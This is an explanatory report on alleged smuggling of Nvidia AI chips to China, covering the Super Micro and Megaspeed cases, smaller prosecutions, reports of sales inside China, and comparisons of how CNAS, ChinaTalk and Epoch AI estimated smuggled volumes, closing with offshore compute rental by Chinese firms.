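Sun changed his plea to guilty on October 8, 2026. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the government and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The export-control count alone carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

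Sun's plea establishes that there was a conspiracy and that he belonged to it, but not that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. It also proves nothing against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, though Sun may become a witness. A judge moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang has never appeared in court.

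Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company says the men broke its rules and that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. It has ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two, and Liaw has left the board. If the allegations are true, a founder of the company was evading its compliance team, and he knew what the team would check.

### Shao and the second indictment

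On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, alongside Liaw and Chang. It also names Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, as one of the customers behind the orders, but Megaspeed is not a defendant.

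Shao owns several companies, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors allege that he paid for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his companies to hide who was buying. One of the customers was allegedly a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive and is probably in China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

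Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the alleged sequence of events. In late February 2025, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not become a customer because it could not pass the checks. Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and said in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Such servers usually have eight GPUs each, so the order would have included more than 8,000 GPUs.

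Around April 1, Liaw texted Shao to thank him for "bringing big business". In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list. In July, Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked him to "quickly order 256 servers". That autumn, Liaw sent Shao a screenshot of a *New York Times* article about Megaspeed, with a headline about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

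If prosecutors have quoted these messages fairly, Liaw will find them hard to explain, because they suggest that he knew Super Micro had refused a customer and helped the customer buy anyway. To convict him, though, prosecutors must prove that he wilfully took part in sending the servers to China, not just that he got round his employer's rules. Wilfulness is a stricter test than the "knowledge" that is enough for a civil penalty. A message asking for an order also does not show where the servers went or whether Super Micro delivered them.

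This appears to be the first public accusation by US law enforcement that ties Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (Associated Press, 2026) calls it the Trump administration's "most definitive allegation to date" against the company. Reporters had already been asking about Megaspeed for more than a year, mainly because of a count of its GPUs.

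### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023 and led it until 2025. The company rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and within about two years it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff inspected Megaspeed's sites and listed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the total, that nobody outside Megaspeed has located. Epoch AI values them at about $1.7 billion and estimates that around 80% are B200s.

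This gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that chips were smuggled. The first number is everything Megaspeed imported over more than two years, while the second is only what Nvidia saw at particular sites. Some GPUs may have been in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit, and Megaspeed may have legally sold others. Epoch AI therefore includes zero in its range for how many of the missing chips were diverted. Its range for the Super Micro case starts at half of the servers, because it considers an indictment stronger evidence than press reports.

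Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. It has not publicly explained where the other GPUs are.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, answered questions about Megaspeed under oath in early December 2026. He said Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and he promised to "get to the bottom" of it. He told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had difficulty controlling diversion because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". According to a Fortune headline on the hearing, he put Megaspeed on the no-sell list because it would not open some boxes.

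If Nvidia did not count the supposed contents of unopened boxes, that may explain part of the gap. But given the use of replica servers, a customer's refusal to open a box is not very reassuring.

Huang's point about distant customers fits the Super Micro case, where the chips went from Nvidia to a server builder, Company-1 and then brokers. It is less convincing for Megaspeed, because Epoch AI reports that Megaspeed got some of its hardware directly from Nvidia. Nvidia had also looked into the company before accepting it as a customer. Its top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns at the time, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). A new company with no revenue that orders billions of dollars' worth of chips seems to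 fit what BIS means by a red flag, but many honest cloud companies are also new and spend heavily before they earn anything.

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part in any smuggling. Two days before the new indictment, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

The new indictment does not explain the missing 50,000 GPUs either. It concerns Super Micro servers that other companies allegedly ordered for Megaspeed and its customers, so they would not appear among Megaspeed's own imports. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Megaspeed's known suppliers were Nvidia and the server builder Aivres, and that Company-1 appeared to be a different company. If Megaspeed was involved in diverting both the missing GPUs and these servers, the total is larger than the gap in its inventory.

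### The rack in Shanghai

Reporters have found a few restricted machines at a Chinese site with links to Megaspeed's founder. In November 2026, Bloomberg found loan documents that two companies had filed with Chinese regulators. One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Shipping this model to China has always required a US licence. The reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

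The rack has not been traced any further. Gigabyte said it follows the law, but would not say who first bought the rack. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm that belongs to a Shanghai government agency. At the time, it listed a Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site.

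Together these machines contain only a few hundred GPUs, a tiny fraction of the 50,000. How they got to Shanghai is still unclear. The owners' openness may be more telling. They described the machines in papers for a bank and a regulator, in one case down to the serial number, and evidently did not expect trouble from the Chinese authorities. A publicly owned lender accepted restricted American hardware as part of an ordinary loan application.

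### The smaller cases

The table lists the main cases and what is known about their size, route and legal status. Sizes are chip counts from Epoch AI, except those given in dollars.

| Case | Size | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers; at least $510 million allegedly reached China | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw denies the charges; Chang and Shao are at large |
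| Megaspeed | About 50,000 GPUs not located | Singapore and Malaysia | Under US and Singaporean investigation; not charged |
| Aperia and Li Ming | About 15,600 H100s | Singapore and Malaysia | Fraud charges in Singapore, February 2025 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | United States to China | Guilty plea, October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged, August 2025 |
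| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | "Millions of dollars" of chips | Thailand | Three people charged, March 2026 |

The case of Hao Global, a Texas company, is the clearest of these because the owner, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted the offence. He and the company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China, based on the plea deal. At about $25,000 each, they would have cost $44 million, little more than a quarter of the total. The sums in the other cases may also fall once courts establish how many of the chips ordered actually arrived.

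Prosecutors allege that the owners of Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never sold any property, used it to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say that 400 A100s reached China and that the authorities stopped two later shipments of newer chips. Two people allegedly set up ALX Solutions, in California, soon after the first controls in 2022 and sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia.

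The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another alleged plan to ship chips through Thailand. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth from a Californian hardware company. Prosecutors announced the charges on March 25, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). The charges concern a plan to export chips, so they provide little evidence of how many reach China.

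New cases keep appearing. Constantin reports that in early October 2026, a week before Sun's plea became public, prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. His case would be larger than any of the other American cases except Super Micro's.

### Singapore's fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud. Press reports linked two of them to Aperia, a local cloud company. The third was Li Ming, a Chinese citizen. Prosecutors allege that the men lied to their server suppliers about who would use the machines. Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million, to Aperia and about 5,600, worth $140 million, to Li.

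The charges do not mention American export controls, since Singapore does not directly enforce other countries' unilateral controls. But lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime there regardless of where the goods go next, so prosecutors do not have to prove that any chips reached China. A minister said at the time that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that investigators did not know whether that was their final destination.

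This makes the case easier to win but less useful as evidence of smuggling, because the court could convict all three men without ever establishing where the 15,600 chips ended up.

### What reporters found on sale

The court cases mostly cover how chips leave the United States. Reporters have looked at sales in China, where selling the chips is legal and sellers are willing to talk.

In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors that advertised restricted Nvidia chips online, and spoke to 25 of them. Many said they had dozens of chips to sell each month. In August the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have such chips, and interviewed 11 sellers. One said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

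Some deals in Epoch AI's list are tiny. A college student brought in six A100s, and a merchant in Shenzhen handled 60. Others are as large as the smaller criminal cases. A broker who called himself Mike sold 4,800 H100s for $230 million, and one who called himself William arranged the sale of 2,400 to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances for $120 million. William's order was so big that Nvidia sent people to check that the equipment was properly installed, but the equipment still went to China.

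The prices help explain why people take the risk. Mike's chips sold for about $48,000 each and William's for $50,000. In a third deal, Leslie Zhou sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, or a little over $50,000 each. Epoch AI puts the manufacturer's price of Zhou's chips at about $50 million, so the people between the factory and the customer shared more than $50 million. Mike's chips had cost about $180 million to buy, which left a smaller margin. The sellers supplied these figures and had reasons to make their businesses sound impressive. But the prices are similar, and they fit Epoch AI's general finding that smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

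In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a much larger market, in which sellers had moved more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips into China in about three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20 that April. Buyers most wanted the B200, which was also one of the easiest chips to find. One seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion represents about 24,000 chips.

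Some of these may be the same chips that prosecutors describe. The $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment went to China in the same three months, and the *Financial Times* repeatedly found Super Micro's products, including at Gate of the Era, though it also found servers from Dell and Asus. Epoch AI could not tell how far the two sets overlap, so adding the sums together would probably count many chips twice. The two accounts also support each other, because prosecutors and reporters, working separately and from opposite ends of the trade, both found large numbers of B200s on their way to China in the spring of 2025.

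### What the cases have in common

Chips usually travelled in complete servers, and the smugglers relied mainly on false paperwork, in which a company outside China claimed to be the final user. A server with eight GPUs is heavy, and a rack like the one in Shanghai weighs more than a tonne. Freight companies moved the servers by the thousand. CSIS's argument that controls cannot work because chips are too small and easy to conceal does not describe these cases well.

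Epoch AI points out that every known case of diversion went through a middleman. This may be partly because middlemen are easier to detect, since they have to advertise to find customers and they leave records with suppliers. A large Chinese company that quietly set up its own buyer abroad would be much harder for a reporter to find.

In the two biggest cases, a company or regulator noticed a problem early. Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June. BIS put a hold on Company-1 long before the indictment. Each step blocked only one named company. According to prosecutors, Liaw and Shao got around Super Micro's hold by placing the order under another company's name.

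Prosecutors have mostly caught people who live in the United States or travel there. Liaw and Sun were arrested in California, while Chang and Shao are still free. None of the American cases has put a Chinese buyer on trial. The record probably exaggerates the American part of the trade, because the FBI can arrest few people and seize few documents when a Malaysian reseller sells to a Hong Kong broker.

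The Super Micro case falls between the $1 billion of trade that Amodei thought smugglers could hide and the $10 billion he thought they would struggle to hide. If the allegations are true, one company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers over about two years, most of them for China. The authorities then stopped it, which supports his view that very large schemes get noticed. But several schemes of this size could run at once, and prosecuting smugglers does not recover chips that have already reached China.

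### Why Singapore and Malaysia keep appearing

Before November 2026, sellers could usually ship to many other countries without a US licence, and smugglers could have used those instead, but a large order from Singapore or Malaysia looks normal. Singapore is a regional centre for trade and finance where many international companies place their orders, and Malaysia has built many data centres just across the border. An order for 1,000 servers from a new cloud company would attract attention in most places, but dozens of companies in the region were placing such orders for legitimate reasons.

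The legal rental trade with Chinese firms also gave smugglers a cover story. A cloud company with Chinese customers, Chinese funding and a sudden need for tens of thousands of GPUs could be running a lawful rental business, a smuggling operation or both. Megaspeed is under suspicion because GPUs are missing from its data centres. If all 136,000 had been there, serving Chinese customers, prosecutors would have had little basis to object under American law.

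Singapore has done more than Malaysia to pursue individuals. Besides the fraud case, its authorities are investigating Megaspeed, and Huang testified that he had learned they had detained Alice Huang. Singapore depends on its reputation for honest trade and does not want American suppliers to start treating every order from the country as suspect.

Malaysia instead changed its rules. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone who exports, tranships or moves American AI chips through the country needs a permit and must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Smugglers who repack servers in unmarked boxes will not apply for a permit. The rule's main value is that it makes moving the chips without one an offence under Malaysian law, so Malaysian officials can seize a shipment without having to enforce an American rule, though they still have to identify which shipments contain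 the chips.

If Singapore and Malaysia become difficult, a company like Company-1 can register somewhere else, although it will have to find a country where an order for thousands of servers looks just as ordinary. The cases already include Thailand, Taiwan and a company in Japan, and Stan notes that sellers often send smuggled products first to wherever there are no restrictions.

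## How many chips have been smuggled

By April 2026, Epoch AI had collected allegations covering about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, with the combined computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Some of those chips may never have reached China, but the list omits any smuggling that reporters and prosecutors have not found, so the true total is probably much higher.

Three groups have tried to estimate the whole trade. CNAS gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 piece by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates about 452,000 H100e through the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates 660,000 H100e for the same period, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

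### Why nobody has a count

Nvidia and the server builders are best placed to know where chips go, but CNAS argues that the law gives them little reason to look beyond their own customers. BIS had just six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

Outside researchers have learned more about chip smuggling to Russia, because they could trace the chips inside Russian military equipment that Ukrainian soldiers captured. Nobody can trace the chips inside a Chinese data centre this way.

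Researchers have two kinds of evidence about how many chips have been smuggled. Indictments and press investigations show some chips leaving the legal supply chain, and reporters can see some chips on sale in China. With both kinds, researchers count the chips they know about and then guess how many more there are.

Because each guess is a range, all three groups used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from every range, works out a total and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The median is the middle total, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The spread of totals reflects the researchers' uncertainty about their guesses, but the method can't correct a starting range that was wrong.

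### Chips and computing power

How much computing power has been smuggled depends on the type of chip as well as the number, since a B200 has seven or eight times the computing power of an A100. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025 but their total computing power tripled, because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells.

The table lists the two measures separately. Except for ChinaTalk's own 2024 figure, its numbers come from Epoch AI's comparison of the models, which puts CNAS's median at 136,000 chips and converts it to H100e.

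| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | (uses CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range, both years (H100e) | – | 194,000–1.3 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

Some estimates count chips and others count H100 equivalents, and the two are easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which fits Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips. The number is also close to ChinaTalk's 452,000, but that figure is in H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI puts the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates together at only about 378,000 chips.

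### CNAS's estimate for 2024

CNAS modelled two ways of getting chips into China. In one, many small sellers bring them in through shell companies. The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 sellers, and CNAS found a similar number when it searched Chinese websites. Some shops might be fake, some sellers might run several shops and others might not advertise, so CNAS used a range of 38 to 150 sellers. It assumed that each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

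Because these ranges are so wide, the sensible midpoint is the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends). That gives about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, or roughly 117,000 chips a year.

In CNAS's other scenario, a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders chips openly, keeps some for show and sends the rest to China. CNAS allowed for one to ten of these fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40–99% of them. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 60,000 chips a year. But CNAS thought there was only a 20% chance that smugglers were using cloud fronts on this scale in 2024, so the fronts add little to its median estimate.

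That 20% now looks low. Company-1 and Megaspeed, the buyers in the two largest cases, ordered chips on about the scale that CNAS imagined for a cloud front, and both were buying by 2024. If either was diverting a large share of its chips that year, CNAS was wrong to treat this route as unlikely.

The small-seller calculation, by contrast, may be too high. The press reports CNAS compiled suggested that a seller handled about 200 chips a year on average, but CNAS used roughly that figure as the bottom of its range. If 75 sellers handled 200 chips each, the total would be only 15,000.

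CNAS had reasons to estimate a higher total. Reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and they might have missed the most professional operations. But CNAS also accepts that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones. There is too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger, and this could change the total by a factor of ten.

Two rough checks suggest that 15,000 is too low. A Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. CNAS also found 57 online listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who gave their stock, those selling servers had an average of about 1,200 GPUs and those selling cards had about 400. If the other sellers had as many, the total was 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 GPUs.

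CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings are probably fake, and several sellers may have been advertising the same stock. The biggest deals probably never appear on a public website. The listings are good evidence that a market exists, but they don't reliably indicate its size.

In 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. Their 2025 median is eleven times as high, mainly because of press reports that appeared in between. Their 90% range is 20,000 to 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. They warn that they have probably underestimated the difficulties because they concentrated on how large-scale smuggling could succeed.

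### ChinaTalk's addition for 2025

In ChinaTalk, Zakaria used CNAS's figure for 2024 and ran a new simulation for 2025. He expected more smuggling in 2025 because the B200 had become available and Washington had stopped sales of the H20. His median estimate was 312,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000.

Before prosecutors announced the Super Micro case in March 2026, the same simulation gave a median of 240,000. Zakaria then raised the lower end of his range, and the median rose by 30%. He warns that a single piece of news can change the estimate this much.

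Zakaria counted all of CNAS's 140,000 chips as H100s, reasoning that smugglers would not bother with older models. According to Epoch AI, about one-third of the chips in CNAS's own model were A100s, which lowers its 2024 total to the equivalent of 103,000 H100s. Zakaria may be closer to the truth, since Epoch AI's list of cases contains fewer than 500 A100s.

His 90% range is probably too wide. He seems to have added the low ends of the two years' ranges (17,500 + 176,000) and the high ends (780,000 + 565,000). But both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless whatever made one estimate wrong also affected the other.

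A companion article estimated China's compute from what its AI companies would need and reached almost the same total as Zakaria, about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement does little to confirm Zakaria's smuggling estimate, because smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of the total, and doubling or halving their number would not change it much.

### Epoch AI's diversion route

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so counting at either end should give about the same answer.

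Epoch AI starts its diversion estimate with the 282,000 H100e in the alleged cases. It reduces that figure to allow for uncertainty about how many chips in each case reached China, and applies a general discount because reports can be wrong. Finally, it divides the result by the estimated share of smuggling that has come to light.

A hand calculation shows how this works:

1. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of it went to China, so take three-quarters, or about 106,000.
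2. Megaspeed's missing GPUs account for 111,000. Epoch AI's range runs from none to all of them, so take half, or about 55,000.
3. The remaining cases add about 30,000, for a subtotal of 191,000.
4. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reports is 80%, which leaves about 150,000.
5. If the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 150,000 ÷ 0.25, or 600,000 H100e.

The last step matters far more than the others:

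| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This hand calculation simplifies Epoch AI's simulation, which draws each value at random instead of fixing it at a midpoint. For the diversion route, the simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the hand calculation gives nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty seems to come from that input.

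### Epoch AI's resale route

Epoch AI estimated resales by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it took the ranges for both numbers from CNAS. Some chips bypass these sellers because Chinese companies arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI also estimated the sellers' share of the trade, which it put at 82%, with a range of 57–96%.

The midpoints used earlier give 117,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 raises that to about 143,000. If the share is 57% instead of 82%, the total is about 205,000. Epoch AI combined the two routes to reach its final figure of 169,000 chips for 2024. The hand calculation is probably low because a few very large sellers raise the average well above the midpoint.

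Epoch AI also changed how sales volumes vary between sellers. Each seller has its own volume, but the volumes also rise and fall together with the market. Applying a single average volume to every seller would let one high draw make the whole market enormous, while drawing each seller's volume independently would make the total look much more certain than it is, because high and low draws cancel out.

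Less was reported about the number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to 20–200. It also allowed for much bigger sellers between April and July, when the H20 was off the market. Gate of the Era's sales in those three months were almost $400 million, or nearly 10,000 chips at about $42,000 each, so Epoch AI raised its upper limit per seller from 12,000 chips a year to 40,000.

The resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

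### How the two routes become one number

Epoch AI combined the two routes by averaging their simulated totals, with more weight on diversion because the court cases give specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale route's 700,000 than to the diversion route's 530,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging raises the median because both sets of results include a few very high totals.

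Averaging also narrows the range, because when one route gives a very low estimate in a run, the other usually gives a more ordinary one. The narrower range is justified if the two routes go wrong for unrelated reasons, but averaging won't cancel out a mistake they share.

A more cautious method would pick one of the two routes at random in each run. The median would then be between 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. The 90% range would start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true figure is above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with the diversion route, whose range starts at 180,000.

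### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, based partly on research suggesting that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier transactions. In the Super Micro case, for example, prosecutors reconstructed a scheme that they say had been going on since 2023.

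Tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to find out how much evasion their ordinary checks miss, but nothing like that exists for AI chips. The random inspections that CNAS proposed in 2023 would have helped estimate how many are smuggled.

Epoch AI's report also gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. Their medians are almost the same, so the discrepancy hardly changes the middle of the estimate. In the hand calculation, using 60% instead of 80% raises the low end from 190,000 to 250,000 H100e.

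A detection rate of 25% implies that about 450,000 H100e of smuggling has not become public, roughly three times as much as the alleged Super Micro scheme. That could mean a few more large schemes or many small ones. Investigators may already know about some of it, as they did with Company-1, but Epoch AI counts a case as undetected until it becomes public.

It is also unclear how the cases added to the list since April 2026 should change the estimate. If the detection rate stays at 25%, a newly discovered scheme of 10,000 H100e adds 40,000 to the total. But investigators may equally be catching up with smuggling that the estimate already included as undetected, in which case the detection rate should rise and the total should stay the same.

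In an interview with Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the trade to an iceberg and says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is under water. If the visible part is 150,000 H100e, the total would be 300,000 at 50% and 1.5 million at 90%.

### Whether the same chips appear twice

Super Micro and Megaspeed together account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI counted them separately, but the U.S. Department of Justice linked them in the December 2026 indictment, so some chips might be on the list twice.

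That could be true only if a server that Company-1 bought was also among those that Megaspeed imported and Nvidia's staff did not find. The new charges do not describe such an overlap. Comparing the serial numbers would settle the question, but nobody has published them.

If all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing GPUs were also among the 80,000 in the Super Micro case, the largest possible overlap, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100e. Without Megaspeed, the hand calculation gives about 440,000 instead of 600,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate would fall by a smaller percentage, because the resale route does not depend on either case.

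Events in late 2026 also give reasons to raise the estimate. Epoch AI had only press reports when it allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing GPUs had gone to China. Prosecutors now say that people working for Megaspeed sent other servers there, which makes an innocent explanation for the missing GPUs less likely. The order that Liaw allegedly arranged through a Japanese company may not be on Epoch AI's list. Sun's guilty plea also makes the Super Micro case harder to dismiss.

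Double counting could affect the estimate, but even in the worst case it would change it much less than lowering the assumed detection rate from 25% to 10% would.

### Three estimates from much the same evidence

The three models give similar estimates, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk used CNAS's 2024 figure unchanged, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and the volume each handled. Those ranges come largely from a handful of articles published in the summer of 2024 by the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and The Information, a technology news site. If the sellers in those articles exaggerated their sales, all three estimates are too high.

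The same problem affects Epoch AI's two estimates, but the overlap is small. Five of the twelve cases on its diversion list also appear on its resale list, and together they account for only about 9,000 H100e, a small part of the total. Most of the diversion estimate comes from the Super Micro indictment and Bloomberg's count of Megaspeed's GPUs, neither of which relies on interviews with sellers in China.

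The diversion route is therefore the closest thing to an independent check on CNAS's method. Its median is about a quarter below that of the resale route, which is mildly reassuring. But because the detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, the diversion estimate could have matched almost any plausible resale figure.

All three models also count every chip that arrived, whether or not it works. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled hardware, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. ChinaTalk's estimate does not subtract chips that have burned out.

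### Lower figures

Nvidia has publicly addressed whether smugglers get past its checks, but not the size of the trade. In the introduction to a podcast with Steve Burke of the hardware channel Gamers Nexus, Lawfare sums up the company's answer to whether GPUs are being smuggled into China as "Nvidia says no." Burke's three-hour documentary follows the smuggling chain and includes people in mainland China speaking on the record. The film is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it traces too few chips to show how common it is.

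After prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over the alleged plan to ship servers through Thailand, Nvidia told a trade publication that its checks had worked and that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us" (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia may well be right, but this does not lower Epoch AI's estimate, which already leaves out attempts known to have failed. Jensen Huang also took for granted in his Senate testimony in December that some diversion happens.

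Epoch AI knew of only two other public estimates of the total, by CNAS and ChinaTalk, and neither came from a government. Zakaria hopes the US government has a better estimate that it hasn't published.

A strict count would include only the chips that American prosecutors have specifically said reached China, or that a plea deal indicates did. These are the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers, the 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case and the 400 A100s in the Janford Realtor case. Together they come to about 18,000 chips, or perhaps 30,000 H100e, which is less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

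Feldgoise says the known schemes together set a minimum for the trade. Epoch AI is more careful and says its list of allegations is neither a minimum nor a maximum, since some of them could be false. The figure of 18,000 chips is closer to a true minimum, though no jury has yet ruled on the largest part of it. It would be a good estimate of the whole trade only if prosecutors had already found nearly every smuggler and most of the sellers who talked to reporters had invented their stock.

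The models stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thought smuggling might slow in 2026, because the authorities had broken up several large operations and the US had formally loosened its export controls. But China then let in few of the chips that the US had approved, and Blackwell chips remained off limits, so many of the smugglers' customers still had reason to buy smuggled chips.

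## How Chinese firms rent computing power abroad

Offshore rental was generally legal until November 2026, so prosecutors had little reason to document it. Most of the evidence comes from company filings and people who spoke to reporters.

### Who buys the chips and what the customer gets

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, rents about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The *Wall Street Journal* traced how the chips got there, and Tom's Hardware summarises the route in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sells chips to Aivres, an American server builder that also supplied Megaspeed. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Indosat had the racks at its own site by October 2025, and INF Tech signed a contract to use them.

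Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought anything, so the seller and the buyer both knew that a Chinese company would use the chips. Lawyers still considered the deal legal because an Indonesian company owned the racks and kept them in Indonesia.

Some deals go through an intermediary between the data centre and the customer. Datasection, a Japanese former marketing services firm, rents out chips near Osaka under a contract with a Tokyo partner, but the user is Tencent, according to people who know the deal. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), which retells a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that Datasection agreed to buy 5,000 B200 chips for $272 million and signed a three-year contract worth $406 million for the site.

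The contract price is about $3.09 per chip per hour ($406 million ÷ (5,000 chips × 26,280 hours)). The $406 million covers the chips in full and leaves $134 million for power, space, staff and interest. Datasection still owns the chips at the end, and the customer can extend the contract for two more years.

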